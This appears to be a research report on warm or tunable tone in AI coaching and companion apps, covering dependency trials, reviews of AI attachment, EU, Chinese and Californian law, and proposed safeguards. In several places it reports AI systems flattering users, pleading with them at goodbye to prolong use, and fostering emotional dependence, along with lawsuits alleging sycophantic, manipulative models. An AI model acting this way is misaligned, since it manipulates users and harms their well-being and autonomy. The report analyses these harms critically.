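The reliance measure combines wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions with having used its information or advice. Some of this reliance is harmless, and people who spent the month debating policy had little advice about their own lives to act on. Still, personal topics raised reliance three times as much as warmth did, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. If a coaching app asks Maya every evening how she feels, that may affect her reliance more than the warmth of its replies.

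Warmth had its largest effect on what people thought the AI was. Most participants still saw it as a tool, but those who used the warm AI did so much less firmly. A month with the warm AI also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious (by about 5 points), though a single conversation did not change that belief.

### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide the people who fare worst, so the researchers also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had increased or decreased.

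| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They describe the pattern in the last row as a signal of dependency. To express how much warmth added to it, they borrowed a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

If 25% of people get headaches on a drug and 21% get them without it, the difference is 4 percentage points and the number needed to harm (NNH) is 1 / 0.04 = 25. One additional person gets a headache for every 25 who take the drug, and the other headaches would have happened anyway.

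The number needed to harm (NNH) was 23 for the warm AI compared with the cool one. Together with the paper's odds ratio, this implies that roughly 25% of people showed the dependency pattern with the warm AI and 21% with the cool one. The NNH was 11 for the warm AI with personal topics compared with the cool AI with policy topics, or roughly 27% against 18%. The second comparison is more relevant to companion apps because emotional companionship combines warmth with personal talk.

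The NNH is good evidence that warmth makes the combination of falling liking and rising sadness more common, but it doesn't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent in the ordinary sense. The sorting depended mainly on the direction of change, so a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly went into the last row. It ignored how high the ratings were. Someone whose rating of a warm AI fell from 80 to 75 could count as showing signs of dependency, while someone whose rating of a cool AI rose from 50 to 55 could not, even though the first person enjoyed the conversations more throughout. Because the warm AI's ratings started high and its novelty wore off, more of its users were bound to show falling liking.

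### A month without much benefit

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The warm AI made no detectable difference to either, so the trial found no benefit that might make up for a little sadness at the end. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm from warmth.

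People felt slightly better right after talking to the warm AI, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The researchers think the personal group missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed, because the policy group had improved compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, while the personal group had not changed. This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on the less secure comparison between the two trials. The paper also gives the policy group's gain as 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. These figures can't both be right, since the estimate should be near the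 centre of an interval of this kind.

### Memory made little difference

In this trial, whether the AI remembered a person's life or started afresh each day had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Memory also had no significant effect on health and mostly none on attachment. It did move people 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, and it made AI seem a little more conscious.

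People noticed the memory. Those who had it gave an average of 84 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 for those who didn't. But warm models with no memory seemed more personalised than cool ones, by 13 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that friendliness creates an illusion of personalisation, which would mean that real memory adds less.

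This is mildly reassuring about the risk that Maya will become attached to a coach that stores her notes. It is not evidence about the other dangers of stored details, such as helping a model work out which excuses she likes to hear.

### An engaging voice and a neutral one

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Some typed, and others spoke with one of two voices, one instructed to be lively and emotionally engaging and the other to be formal and even. Participants also received different instructions about what to discuss. They had 31,857 conversations, a little more than one per person per day.

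The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Users of the engaging voice did not have the worst outcomes, which suggests that warmth was not the main danger. Voice users had somewhat better outcomes than people who typed, after adjustment for how long they had used ChatGPT. This advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice, so a cooler manner gave no visible protection to the people who talked most.

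How much people used ChatGPT better predicted how they fared. People who used it longer or were lonely at the start tended to have worse outcomes, and the 10% who used it most showed more signs of dependence and spent less time with other people. An analysis of more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations similarly found that a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges, while most people used it for neutral or practical purposes.

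But people were randomly assigned only a voice, not an amount of use, and lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more because they are lonely. Controlling for length of use can also hide differences between voices. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer does harm, an analysis that compares only people with equal use will miss that harm.

The two trials therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Kirk and colleagues fixed the length of the conversations, so they could isolate the effect of warmth but could not observe anyone losing track of time. In the ChatGPT trial, people could use the system more or less as they liked, so heavy use could emerge, but its causes were hard to identify. Neither trial has shown whether a warm AI turns moderate users into heavy ones, which is probably the most important question about dependence.

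### Attachment, addiction or neither

Psychologists disagree about what to call these bonds. In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none demonstrates either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

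Their standard requires more than fondness and frequent use. In classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to be near someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. A habit is problematic only if a person loses control of it, lets it crowd out other priorities, or carries on despite conflict and harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not by itself meet that standard.

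Of the items on this list, Kirk and colleagues found distress at separation and something like turning to the AI with problems. They did not ask whether the AI served as a secure base, and participants could hardly lose control of their use when the researchers had scheduled it. Kirk and colleagues don't claim to have found addiction. They point out that a larger dose of a drug usually creates more dependence, whereas participants resisted the strongest dose of warmth. They think it more likely that AI conversation takes up time people could have spent on something healthier.

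The review team had to reconstruct its selection of studies because the records of its original literature search had not survived, and it does not present the 12 studies as exhaustive. These studies failed to demonstrate addiction, but that is weak evidence about how many people have a serious problem.

Other reviewers also find the evidence weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, judged that only 6 of 22 empirical studies offered at least moderately strong evidence. Measurement is part of the problem. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many questionnaires on "AI dependence" adapt older ones about phones or social media, and some may mix emotional need with practical reliance. A programmer who can't work without a chatbot and a widow who can't sleep without one could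 get similar scores. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, found that five of eight studies on emotional dependence used a framework designed for addiction, even though they were studying attachment. It also reports that people who perceive an AI as warm tend to have more problematic use, though either could lead to the other.

Some evidence supports the stronger words. An article by Harvard D3 on research by De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they answer immediately, affirm steadily and rarely reject anyone. It cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they had a problem, some of whom said that chatbots were disrupting their daily lives. Both studies looked at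 people who chose a companion app or wrote about their addiction, so they can show that severe cases exist but not how common they are.

For a coaching app, much of this dispute is about severity. Maya could waste an hour every evening on a coach she no longer enjoys without being close to a diagnosis. A bond with her coach could also be good for her by the psychologists' own list, because a good coach tries to be more or less a secure base. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, makes a more useful distinction between the strength of a bond and the inability to adapt when it changes. It presents this as a framework to test rather than an established syndrome. A developer could apply it by seeing how users cope when the coach's voice changes or the coach is unavailable for a week.

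### People who confide in companions

Observational studies of people who already use AI companions have less favourable findings than the trials. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 4 August 2026 found that the users who confided most in their companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Yutong Zhang of Stanford University, who led the research, called such companionship a "social snack". DIGIT describes what is probably the same project, a study of over 1,000 Character.AI users and about 413,500 interactions. It found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots.

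The data don't establish SmarterArticles' interpretation that confiding, which normally brings people closer and does them good, does the opposite with an AI. People confide when they are unhappy, and someone with no friends nearby has more reason to be unhappy and fewer alternatives to a chatbot. This alone would produce the pattern, even if confiding helped a little.

Following people over time helps somewhat to separate cause from effect. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted heavier use. Moen's page belongs to the maker of a wellness app, but a meta-analysis of 21 papers, cited in the scoping review on mental health harms, also found a link in both directions. A third factor, such as a divorce, could still cause both loneliness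 and heavier use.

Randomized experiments provide better evidence, and they suggest a weaker effect. *No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which nearly 300 first-year students were randomly assigned to text another student they didn't know, chat with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, though the account doesn't suggest that it made anyone lonelier. This is consistent with the trial of warm and cool AI, in which people assigned to personal conversations for a month ended up only slightly worse off than those assigned to discuss politics. People who confide a great deal in companions therefore probably have low well-being largely because of who they are and what has happened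 to them. Companions may still harm the heaviest users, whom no trial has followed for long.

### From conversations to coaching messages

Coaching messages involve much less contact than any of these trials. Participants in the British trial talked to their AI for between 100 and 200 minutes over the month. A three-sentence daily message takes perhaps 15 seconds to read, or about seven minutes over four weeks. Reading is also weaker contact than conversation, and one conversation had no detectable lasting effect on people's interest in AI companionship. On this evidence, a cheerful daily text is unlikely to make many people dependent. The risk would grow if the app invited Maya to reply, and especially if it asked about her feelings, because it would then resemble the combination with an NNH of 11. Coaching can also last for years, and no one has tested more than four weeks.

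The warm AI did many things that a warm coach needn't do. A message can be kind about three missed runs without inventing a bad week for the coach or hinting that the coach has been looking forward to hearing from the user. The vector increased all these behaviours together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them made people sad to leave. Until someone tests them separately, it seems sensible to keep the kindness and leave out the invented experiences and the longing.

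Participants in the trial didn't choose their AI's tone, as users with a slider would. Choice could let people who dislike effusive messages avoid them and those who tire of warmth turn it down. But it could also do harm if the people who pick the warmest coach are the lonely ones most likely to become attached. Participants had described their ideal AI beforehand, and 56% belonged to a group that was generally keen on human-like AI. The results held after adjusting for this, but the adjustment doesn't show whether the keen group, who would presumably choose warmth, reacted more strongly to it. Kirk and colleagues see letting users choose a persona, as ChatGPT's settings do, as a possible safeguard. However, they warn that these choices are less superficial than they seem, given how much a month of warmth changed what people wanted and believed.

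An experiment could settle this. Researchers would ask every new user of a coaching app which tone they prefer, then randomly assign whether they get it. Among users who wanted a warm coach, comparing those who got one with those who got a plain one would show how warmth affects people who choose it. After some months, the app would stop sending messages for a week or two, and the researchers would record who missed them and who still went running. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the dependency pattern from 21% to 25%, the trial would need well over a thousand people in each group. Hofer and colleagues' month-long study of daily exercise messages had 54 people in total.

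## Laws on emotional influence by AI

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for a trial of that size. As of December 2026, the company behind Maya's coach must comply with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and data-protection law if it has users in Europe, and with rules on human-like AI if it operates in China. It may also have to comply with a California law on companion chatbots. Two more EU laws, on fairness to consumers and on children's safety online, are still proposals. Most of these laws depend on how much harm a message could do, what data the software used to choose its tone, or how much the coach resembles a companion, and none regulates tone as such.

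### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI altogether. The bans have applied since February 2025, and breaking one can cost a large company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first ban concerns manipulation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reprints its wording, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that its conditions are cumulative:

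1. The AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the engagement version of Maya's app delays her goodbye every night by promising one more thing. That may well be a manipulative technique, but losing some sleep and perhaps missing another run is hardly significant harm. The philosophical tests for manipulation don't require significant harm, so an app can count as manipulative under several of them and still be lawful under Article 5.

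The European Commission's guidelines on the bans give the example of a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy habits but exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise to excess, without resting or drinking water. If serious harm such as a heart attack is foreseeable, the ban applies even if the developer intended none of this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes that the ban doesn't require an intention to manipulate. Engineers therefore couldn't defend a guilt-inducing tone by saying they never chose it.

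The Act's preamble also mentions harms that accumulate over time, so the ban could cover a coach that slowly makes someone dependent. Such harm would be difficult to prove. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, warmth had no detectable average effect on emotional health, so a regulator would need evidence that particular people had suffered serious harm.

A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It has the same conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm (Lewis Silkin, 2025). A long depression might count as a disability, but the Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. Maya's discouragement on a Sunday evening would presumably be excluded too, although exploiting it could still fall under the first ban.

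### Mood in a voice and mood in text

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition depend mainly on the kind of data the software uses. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Software can obtain such data from a voice, a face or a heartbeat, but not from the meaning of a typed sentence.

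If an app infers from Maya's flat voice that she is discouraged when she says "I'm fine, just tired", it is recognising emotion in the legal sense, but not if she types those words and it draws the same conclusion from them. The Commission's guidelines exclude inferences from the content of a text but include inferences from the way someone types, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic. Hofer and colleagues' prompt told the model to infer users' moods from what they had written, so it would not make a coach an emotion recognition system.

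Other designs are harder to classify. An app could transcribe Maya's speech and analyse only the transcript, which would probably count as analysing text. Some newer models process audio directly, so they can respond to how she sounds without a separate emotion detector. The developer could argue that the system's purpose is conversation rather than inferring emotions, but that would be hard to defend if they had prompted the model to match her mood.

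Voice can reasonably be treated more strictly than text, because people have less control over their voices than over their words. But whether a coach analyzes voice or text doesn't reliably indicate how much it knows about a user. An LLM could learn far more about Maya's moods from months of her diary entries than from one recording.

The strictest rule for emotion recognition systems is in Article 5, which bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, this exception is narrow and doesn't cover systems for detecting burnout or depression at work.

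Elsewhere, companies may use emotion recognition, but since 2 August 2026 they have had to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. This duty does not require the company to show Maya which mood the system inferred or how her message changed as a result.

The Act also lists emotion recognition systems as high-risk AI, so their developers must meet further requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the postponement doesn't extend to other transparency duties,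 such as those for AI systems that interact directly with people.

Those systems must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. The rule matters for coaches like Mirai, whose prompt forbids the model from saying that it is an AI assistant. A clear notice at set-up might be enough to comply, even if the voice never mentions it again. Developers of systems that generate synthetic audio must also mark the output as synthetic in a form that software can detect. Since 2 December 2026, this has also applied to systems that were on the market before August. A cloned voice like the one in Fang and colleagues' experiment would need such a mark.

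### Consent to the use of mood data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether the coach learns Maya's mood from her voice or her typing. The company needs a legal basis for every use of her personal data and must tell her what it is using the data for. It could probably store a slider setting on the basis that it needs the setting to provide the service she signed up for.

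Health data have stronger protection, and a commercial coaching app usually needs the user's explicit consent to use them. A single note that Maya is fed up after work may not count as health data. But if the app combines her notes with her sleep and heart rate and infers that she is becoming depressed, that inference almost certainly does. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information revealing a sensitive fact indirectly can qualify for the same protection as information stating it directly, so the company can't avoid the rule by not asking about her health.

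Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and explicit consent also requires a clear statement. The app would have to ask Maya something like, "May we use what you write to infer your mood and change how your coach sounds?" Accepting a long set of terms wouldn't be enough. If the coach can work without the inference, she must be able to refuse and still use it. She must also be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. Her consent would cover only the use of her data, not what months of comforting messages might do to her preferences.

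These requirements are a more serious obstacle than the AI Act for an app that infers mood from text without telling users. If the app infers something about Maya's health without her permission, the company is probably breaking the law, even if every message helps her. Regulators have used this law against emotional AI before. The Italian authority's concerns had already led Replika to remove erotic role-play, and in 2025 it fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a legal basis for using people's data.

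The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in a package separate from the amendments to the AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted in July that this package still had to go through the legislative process. Duball reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that Commissioner Michael McGrath discussed it, among other proposals, at a conference in November. McGrath insisted that simplifying the rules did not mean weakening protection.

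### Streaks and off switches

Consumer law may eventually do more than the AI Act to limit everyday pressure, because it can apply even where there is no significant harm. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it. Companies would have 12 months to comply after it entered into force.

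Article 10 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A blacklist would also ban specific practices, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. Together, these provisions could apply to a companion app that pleads with users when they say goodbye, even if they never spend anything. It would be harder to apply them to a single message such as "You're leaving already?"

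Article 17 covers addictive design features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and certain AI interactions. It would mostly require companies to let adults switch them off. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the one on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

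Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, defended this in Ströbele Romero's *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026). She says that addictive design can harm adults too, but that many like streaks for exercising or learning languages. The off switch would have to be "very visible". Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, expects a "stupid cookie banner" instead, with people clicking through choices every time they open an app.

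In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against techniques that companies have tested on them. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to opt in.

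Virkkunen's example is a good argument against banning streaks, but a weaker one against leaving them off until a user chooses them. Maya already answers questions about her goals when she installs a coaching app, and one more would hardly spoil the experience. People who never open the settings then wouldn't get a streak they hadn't chosen.

The proposal also changes the test for vulnerable consumers by recognising that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability, which Sibony and colleagues welcome. But the wording quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement might meet that standard, but missing three runs and having a bad evening probably would not. According to the same analysis, the Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban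 on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such advertising does not contain it.

### Limits on artificial friends for children

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, directly addresses emotional dependence. Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use, according to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Their providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

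Roeingh doubts that providers could tell in advance where attachment ends and dependency begins. A child may not be harmed by a companion chatbot saying once that it missed them, but months of such remarks might do harm. Chatbots can also seem like friends because of how developers train them, a cause that Article 14 doesn't expressly address.

By default, these systems also could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception exists because a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal remark could miss a warning the next day. The rule would make an AI coach much less useful, since a 16-year-old runner would have to explain last week's injury again. Memory had a small effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which is a reason to question the rule, although the participants were adults.

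### China's rules on human-like AI

China has binding rules on emotional AI. Five government departments published the Interim Measures for human-like interactive AI services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks that prompted them.

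China published a draft of the rules in December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft covered AI that communicates like a human and interacts emotionally with people, which left unclear whether it applied only to companions or to virtually all chatbots. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) says the final rules cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in *continuous* emotional interactions. This definition appears to exclude a coach that sends Maya one exercise tip a day, but a coach that asks every evening how she feels and replies as a friend would is much more likely to be covered.

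The draft prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of addicting users or replacing real social contact. It would also have required them to let people leave a companion service easily and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Article 10 of the final version contains a design requirement for providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. Xinhua reports that the services may not generate content for minors that triggers extreme emotional reactions or promotes harmful habits.

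The draft took nearly the opposite approach to EU law on emotional monitoring. It called for providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when someone seemed addicted or in an extreme emotional state. A company can't notice that Maya is becoming dependent without watching her, but it would also learn from the same monitoring when she is easiest to influence. EU law restricts some of that monitoring, which makes some cases of dependence harder to spot.

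### California's companion-chatbot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* was signed by the governor on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the definition in full.

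Calling Maya's app a coach wouldn't exempt it. Customer-service bots and some voice-controlled devices are exempt, but for other chatbots, what the software can do matters more than its purpose, which Bass, Berry & Sims explain is not the deciding factor. A coach that only turns Maya's running data into a daily reminder probably can't meet her social needs, but one that chats, remembers her worries and asks how she is probably can, even if its developers only wanted her to run.

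The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law, which refers to keeping a user's history and sending unsolicited prompts. Many coaching apps do both. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that it makes little sense for policy to separate AI companions from other chatbots people use for companionship, because the risks come from the technology and its design.

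The duties for an app that counts as a companion have little to do with tone. California law requires the operator to say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

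An early version of the bill would have required operators to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use them more, but legislators removed this provision. The law therefore doesn't stop Maya's coach from flattering her or keeping her talking when she tries to say goodbye.

### Lawsuits over emotional design

American courts may address emotional design more directly than California's law does. ZwillGen reports that plaintiffs in several lawsuits have accused chatbot companies of fostering dependency or putting engagement ahead of safety. One of them, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and accepted that the app could be a product with a defective design. The companies agreed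 in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. They allege grave harm, including suicide, and the plaintiffs would need evidence that the model's manner contributed to it. A user whose AI coach praised them too much, without causing such harm, would have no comparable claim.

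### One coaching app, four designs

Suppose Maya's company offers its coach in four designs. In the first, she sets the tone with a visible slider. In the second, the app silently infers her mood from what she types, and in the third, from her voice. In the fourth, her employer provides the coach to its staff. The ban on harmful manipulation applies to all four.

| Design | EU AI Act | EU data-protection law | China and California |
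|---|---|---|---|
| Visible slider | Emotion-recognition rules don't apply | Usually no consent needed for the setting itself | Depends on how companion-like the coach is |
| Silent inference from text | Emotion-recognition rules don't apply | Must disclose the purpose; explicit consent if it reveals health | As above |
| Silent inference from voice | Must disclose the system now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | As for text | As above |
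| Employer provides the coach | Bans inferring emotion from voice, with narrow exceptions | Employees' consent is rarely valid | China: probably exempt. California: uncertain |

The slider has the fewest legal problems, but the law doesn't require it to work well. If its most cheerful setting removes the warning about the race, no provision in the table clearly covers the omission. If the company advertised the slider as changing only the tone, it could be misleading its customers under ordinary consumer law, but Maya could act on this only if she found out that the warning had been removed.

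The two silent designs differ less in practice than they do under the AI Act. The company can learn much the same about Maya by analysing her diary instead of her voice, and so avoid both the notice and the future high-risk duties. Data-protection law limits this, at least when the diary reveals something about her health. It also requires the company to tell Maya what it uses her data for, so neither design can lawfully stay completely silent in the EU.

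In China and California, whether an app legally counts as a companion depends little on who sets the tone or from what data. An app that lets users set the tone with a slider could count as one if its coach is chatty and affectionate, while an app that adjusts a single daily message without telling the user might not.

The version offered through employers faces the most legal difficulty in the EU. European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer, so consent given at work is a weak basis for using mood data. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work applies even if the employee consents. The Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results never reach human resources and don't affect the employment relationship, but a fitness coach doesn't clearly count as training. A developer selling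 to employers would do better to switch off mood inference from voices and keep employees' messages hidden from the employer.

Outside the EU, the employer's position is less clear. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that China's December 2025 draft excluded companies' internal use, which would exempt a staff coach if the final rules kept that exclusion. California exempts bots that a business uses only for its own operations. An employer could argue that a staff coach qualifies because healthier staff are good for operations, but asking Maya about her worries every evening is more personal than supporting operations.

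## Consent and transparency safeguards proposed for tone tuning

The law gives Maya some say over her data but little over how her coach speaks to her. Engineers, coaches, psychologists and AI companies have proposed safeguards that go further. Most are voluntary, and few deal directly with tone tuning.

### Standards, advice and company rules

IEEE, an international engineering association, has two standards on emulated empathy, its term for software's ability to recognise, respond to or imitate feelings. The *Standard for Ethical considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014), published in June 2024, covers any system with this ability, including an AI coach that infers a user's mood. It is meant to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

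IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014.1, 2026) applies to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or similar products. About 70 people worked on it, according to *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, a summary by the Emotional AI Lab of Andrew McStay, who chaired the group. The draft's 29 recommendations address flattery, manipulation and emotional dependency, among other things. A coach that only covers running may fall outside the draft's scope, though its developer could still follow the recommendations.

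The International Coaching Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) fits Maya's app more closely. The federation wrote it with coaches and developers of AI coaching. It sets basic and advanced requirements for AI coaches, but developers can certify themselves and choose which requirements they claim to meet. The federation's web page *Coaching + AI*, current in November 2026, offers a worksheet for scoring a product against the framework.

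The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health, whether or not the makers intended that use. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) offers the closest guidance for AI coaches that speak as the user's ideal self. It presents a design framework for "self-clones", which are chatbots that imitate the user. Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues based the framework on interviews with 16 mental health professionals and six young adults. They built no chatbot and treat their findings as hypotheses.

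OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a detailed public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to flatter users and discourages replies that could make people emotionally reliant on the models. The models don't always follow these rules.

The table lists nine possible safeguards, with the closest proposal for each.

| Safeguard | Main risk | Closest proposal | Evidence |
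|---|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for inferring mood | Hidden influence | American Psychological Association: a right to "mental privacy" | Untested |
| Visible, reversible tone setting | A tone the user didn't choose | International Coaching Federation: adjust tone to the client's preferences | People use sliders, but no test of whether they protect anyone |
| Notice when tone changes | Hidden influence | OpenAI, for model updates; no known proposal for single messages | Indirect and conflicting |
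| Same facts and advice at every setting | Missing warnings, sycophancy | Kelley and Riedl, as an ideal | Extreme warmth in prompts lowered accuracy |
| Limits on the range | Lost accuracy, attachment | No known proposal for a slider | Moderate warmth attached people most |
| Periodic renewal of consent | Outdated preferences | No known proposal for tone | Untested |
| No tuning for time spent | Manipulation, dependence | IEEE 7014.1 | Untested in a trial |
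| Monitoring for dependence | Dependence | American Psychological Association | No tested method |
| A clear way out | Pressure to stay, dependence | Shirvani and colleagues | Manipulative goodbyes kept people longer; better exits untested |

### Permission to infer a mood

The coaching and psychology bodies take almost opposite approaches to clients' moods. The International Coaching Federation's standards require even a basic AI coach to assess the client's emotional state periodically, where the law allows, and to respond appropriately "most of the time". The federation reasons that this can deepen the client's relationship with the coach, prevent disengagement and help keep challenges at the right level of difficulty.

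The same standards require less of developers on consent. A basic system needs only "basic consent" to process data, while detailed control over that data is an advanced requirement. A developer could therefore meet the basic level with one question that covers both Maya's running records and guesses about how she feels.

The American Psychological Association wants lawmakers to create a right to "mental privacy" that would protect data from which AI can infer people's mental or emotional state without their consciously disclosing it. With this right, a user could write about a bad day at work without also having their mood assessed. The association doesn't specify that users should be asked separately for consent to such an assessment, but asking would be a natural way to respect the right.

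An AI coach could also ask users what they want. Guan, Jadnanansing and colleagues worked with 38 young people, parents and youth care workers on how LLMs should adapt their support in *Lived experience in dialogue* (2026). Participants wanted the model to find out what kind of help a young person wanted and leave decisions to them. The researchers warn that a system that continually adjusts may inadvertently influence how young people make sense of their experiences and whether they seek help elsewhere. They turned participants' comments into sample dialogue but have not yet trained or tested a model with it.

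Maya's coach could ask, "Would you like a push today, or some sympathy?" Her answer would be a better guide to the tone she wants than a guess, and she would know why the message had that tone. Being asked every day would become tiresome, so the question is better suited to bad weeks.

### A setting Maya can see and undo

The International Coaching Federation requires a basic AI coach to use a neutral, professional tone. An advanced one must also adjust its tone to clients' preferences and feedback. A visible control, such as a slider, is the most direct way for a client to state a preference, though the federation doesn't specify one.

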